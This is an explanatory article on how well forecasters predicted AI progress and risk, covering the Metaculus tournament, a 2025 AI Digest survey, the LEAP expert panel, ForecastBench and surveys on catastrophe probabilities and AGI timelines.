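### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger tournament on Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards expecting too much or too little progress, which seems at first to contradict Steinhardt's results.

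Prieto worked out where each result fell in the forecast for that question. If forecasts are unbiased, the results should fall evenly across the percentiles from 0 to 100. With 69 questions, the standard test detects an uneven spread only if the share of results below some percentile is wrong by more than about

1.36 ÷ √69 ≈ 0.16.

As many as 66% of the results could therefore have been above the forecasters' medians without the test necessarily noticing.

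The overall figure also combines errors in opposite directions. Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, as Steinhardt's forecasters had, but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of AI papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though not significantly.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the contrast with Steinhardt's contest. With only benchmark questions, the Metaculus forecasters would have looked too cautious. Some of their other questions had little to do with AI progress. One set was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Others were about the number of new papers over six months, which Prieto notes may depend more on conference dates than on growth in the field.

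The forecasting conditions also differed. Prieto used the combined Metaculus forecast as it stood when each question closed, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament had to stop forecasting in October 2022, almost three years before some of their questions resolved. Most of the Metaculus questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or very soon afterwards.

Metaculus did not separate generalists from specialists in this tournament. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered an earlier set of its questions. On questions about quantities, they scored an average of 1.77, compared with 0.70 in this tournament (higher is better). But only 11 of those earlier questions had resolved, and they may have been easier.

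### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, many people who followed AI closely expected very rapid progress. The AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, 73% of whom said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

Half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. As a group, they expected faster progress and much more risk than the tournament's participants did.

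The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Some starting values are ranges because, around the time the survey began, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored far higher on two of the tests.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60–0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55–71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
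| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Before o3, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was around 10% too high. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but the corrected result is almost 13 points above the forecast.

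Even so, unlike the tournament's participants, these forecasters did not consistently guess too low on benchmarks. That doesn't prove they understood AI better, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and many had already seen o3's scores. Their revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure.

They also underestimated at least one danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create such a threat. So people who are very worried about AI in the long run can still underestimate what it will make possible within a year.

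Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the other group. This difference is tiny, since individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

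Ninety percent of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" half must have expected them between 2031 and 2040. The survey therefore can't show how either half would have compared with people who expected AGI in 2080. It also had no separate group of generalists.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a closer successor to the tournament, known as LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The more than 330 experts include computer scientists, economists and AI company staff. The 60 superforecasters qualified through earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, so they come from much the same community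 as the superforecasters of 2022.

In the first three rounds, superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. For example, the median expert thought that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

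The institute first reported that the average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the description of events, not how likely rapid progress was. The institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the mistake.

Results have already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that a score of 33% meant five problems out of 15, so solving one more changes the score by almost seven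 points. But Todd, a member of the panel, gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and AI reached 94% that September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In Todd's comparison, experts were also too cautious, but less so than superforecasters.

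The groups' more recent forecasts look different. The table shows medians, except in the last two rows. Those rows show the average expected impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems beat superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 |
| AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2028 | 2030 |
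| Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 2047 | 2050 |
| Impact by 2040, as forecast in mid-2025 | 7.50 | 7.86 |
| Impact by 2040, as forecast in spring 2026 | 7.89 | 8.06 |

The same 264 people made the impact forecasts in both years, so a change in who answered can't explain the shift. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, which halved the difference between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

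In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. By 2026, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions differ, and LEAP's dates assume that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Experts gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, they put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, their probability would pass 50% around 2057. Still, the superforecasters of 2026 clearly no longer expected AGI much later than the experts did.

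Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. They expected that at the end of 2026, AI would manage software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed in May, METR estimated that a model from Anthropic could already manage tasks of three hours and six minutes at that success rate.

### When AI will match the best forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. Superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts did for AI to win, which may look like the strangest reversal, since they were predicting that AI would soon beat them at forecasting. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

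The superforecasters are the specialists on this subject, so the result fits a rule that people expect faster progress in the field they know best. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives another explanation for the early date. Many superforecasters expected AI to pass the benchmark because they thought its design favoured machines. The benchmark includes many questions about weather, sport and share prices, where quick access to data helps. It also has so many AI entrants that one might eventually win by chance.

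By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them ranked higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which usually require more judgement. AI has not yet clearly beaten the superforecasters, but their forecast of 2028 already looks like the best of the three dates, and it may happen sooner.

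Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts are two years old and that the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. Superforecasters normally do better in teams. Metaculus avoids relying on old forecasts by running regular contests between professionals and AI systems. Its professionals were significantly ahead in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. A better human baseline therefore probably wouldn't change the result much, at least for short-range questions.

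### Risk estimates since the tournament

When LEAP surveyed forecasters about the dangers of AI in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Superforecasters can evidently expect AI to do serious harm and still think it very unlikely to kill a large part of humanity, as they did in 2022.

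The survey also covered AI catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold. Participants answered separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The institute's summary gives the experts' medians.

| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
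| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts thought faster progress would mean more danger. Their 2% forecast for 2100 under slow progress is close to the superforecasters' 2.13% in the tournament, and their 10% under rapid progress is slightly below the tournament AI experts' 12%.

It would be tempting to conclude that the tournament's two groups were simply imagining different speeds. The numbers make that hard to believe. Suppose everyone accepted the 2026 experts' figures of 2% and 10%, and that a superforecaster gave rapid progress a 10% chance while an AI expert gave it 50%. Leaving out intermediate speeds, their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 would be

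0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% and 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%,

a ratio of about 2. The ratio could reach 5 only if one person was certain of slow progress and the other was certain of rapid progress. In the tournament it was 5.6. The calculation does leave out disagreement about what happens to AI after 2030, which could widen the gap.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) tested the same question directly with a smaller group. Eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029, meaning that effective computation would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the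 medians became 20.5% and 18%, which narrowed the gap by about 85% in log-odds.

The groups' estimates of extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a single year, did not converge in the same way. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming threefold or tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Superforecasters cited physical limits and expected people to intervene.

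Eighteen people are too few for precise figures, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Again, the groups also seem to have pictured different things, since experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were divided. But the overall result matches the tournament's postmortem survey, where most of the disagreement about AI's consequences remained even when people assumed the same AI abilities.

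### Whether shorter timelines went with higher risk estimates

Groups that expect AGI soon often give high estimates of risk, as respondents to the 2025 survey did. This is poor evidence that one belief causes the other, because people who follow the same newsletters or belong to the same movement may pick up both.

Correlations within a group are more useful, but there are few of them. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for AGI and a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People with earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation of −0.25 was slightly smaller than the size needed for statistical significance in a group of 59, which is about 0.255. Dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The link might be stronger in a more varied group,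 since everyone in this one expected AGI between 2027 and 2045.

None of this shows whether people raise their risk estimates when they move their forecast dates earlier. AI researchers' median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey, but that change doesn't show whether they also became more worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

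Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact by more than the experts did. Yet 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. This is a reason not to assume that people who come to expect a much larger impact from AI also come to believe it will do more harm than good.

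There is no published evidence either way for the tournament's own participants. The organisers do not appear to have asked the whole group for new dates and risk estimates since the postmortem survey ended in February 2023. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, in which the eleven sceptics barely changed their estimates in spring 2023. That was before most of the progress that led LEAP's superforecasters to raise their forecasts. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute could test the connection by asking its 2026 catastrophe questions again and checking whether the people who changed their AGI dates also changed their risk estimates.
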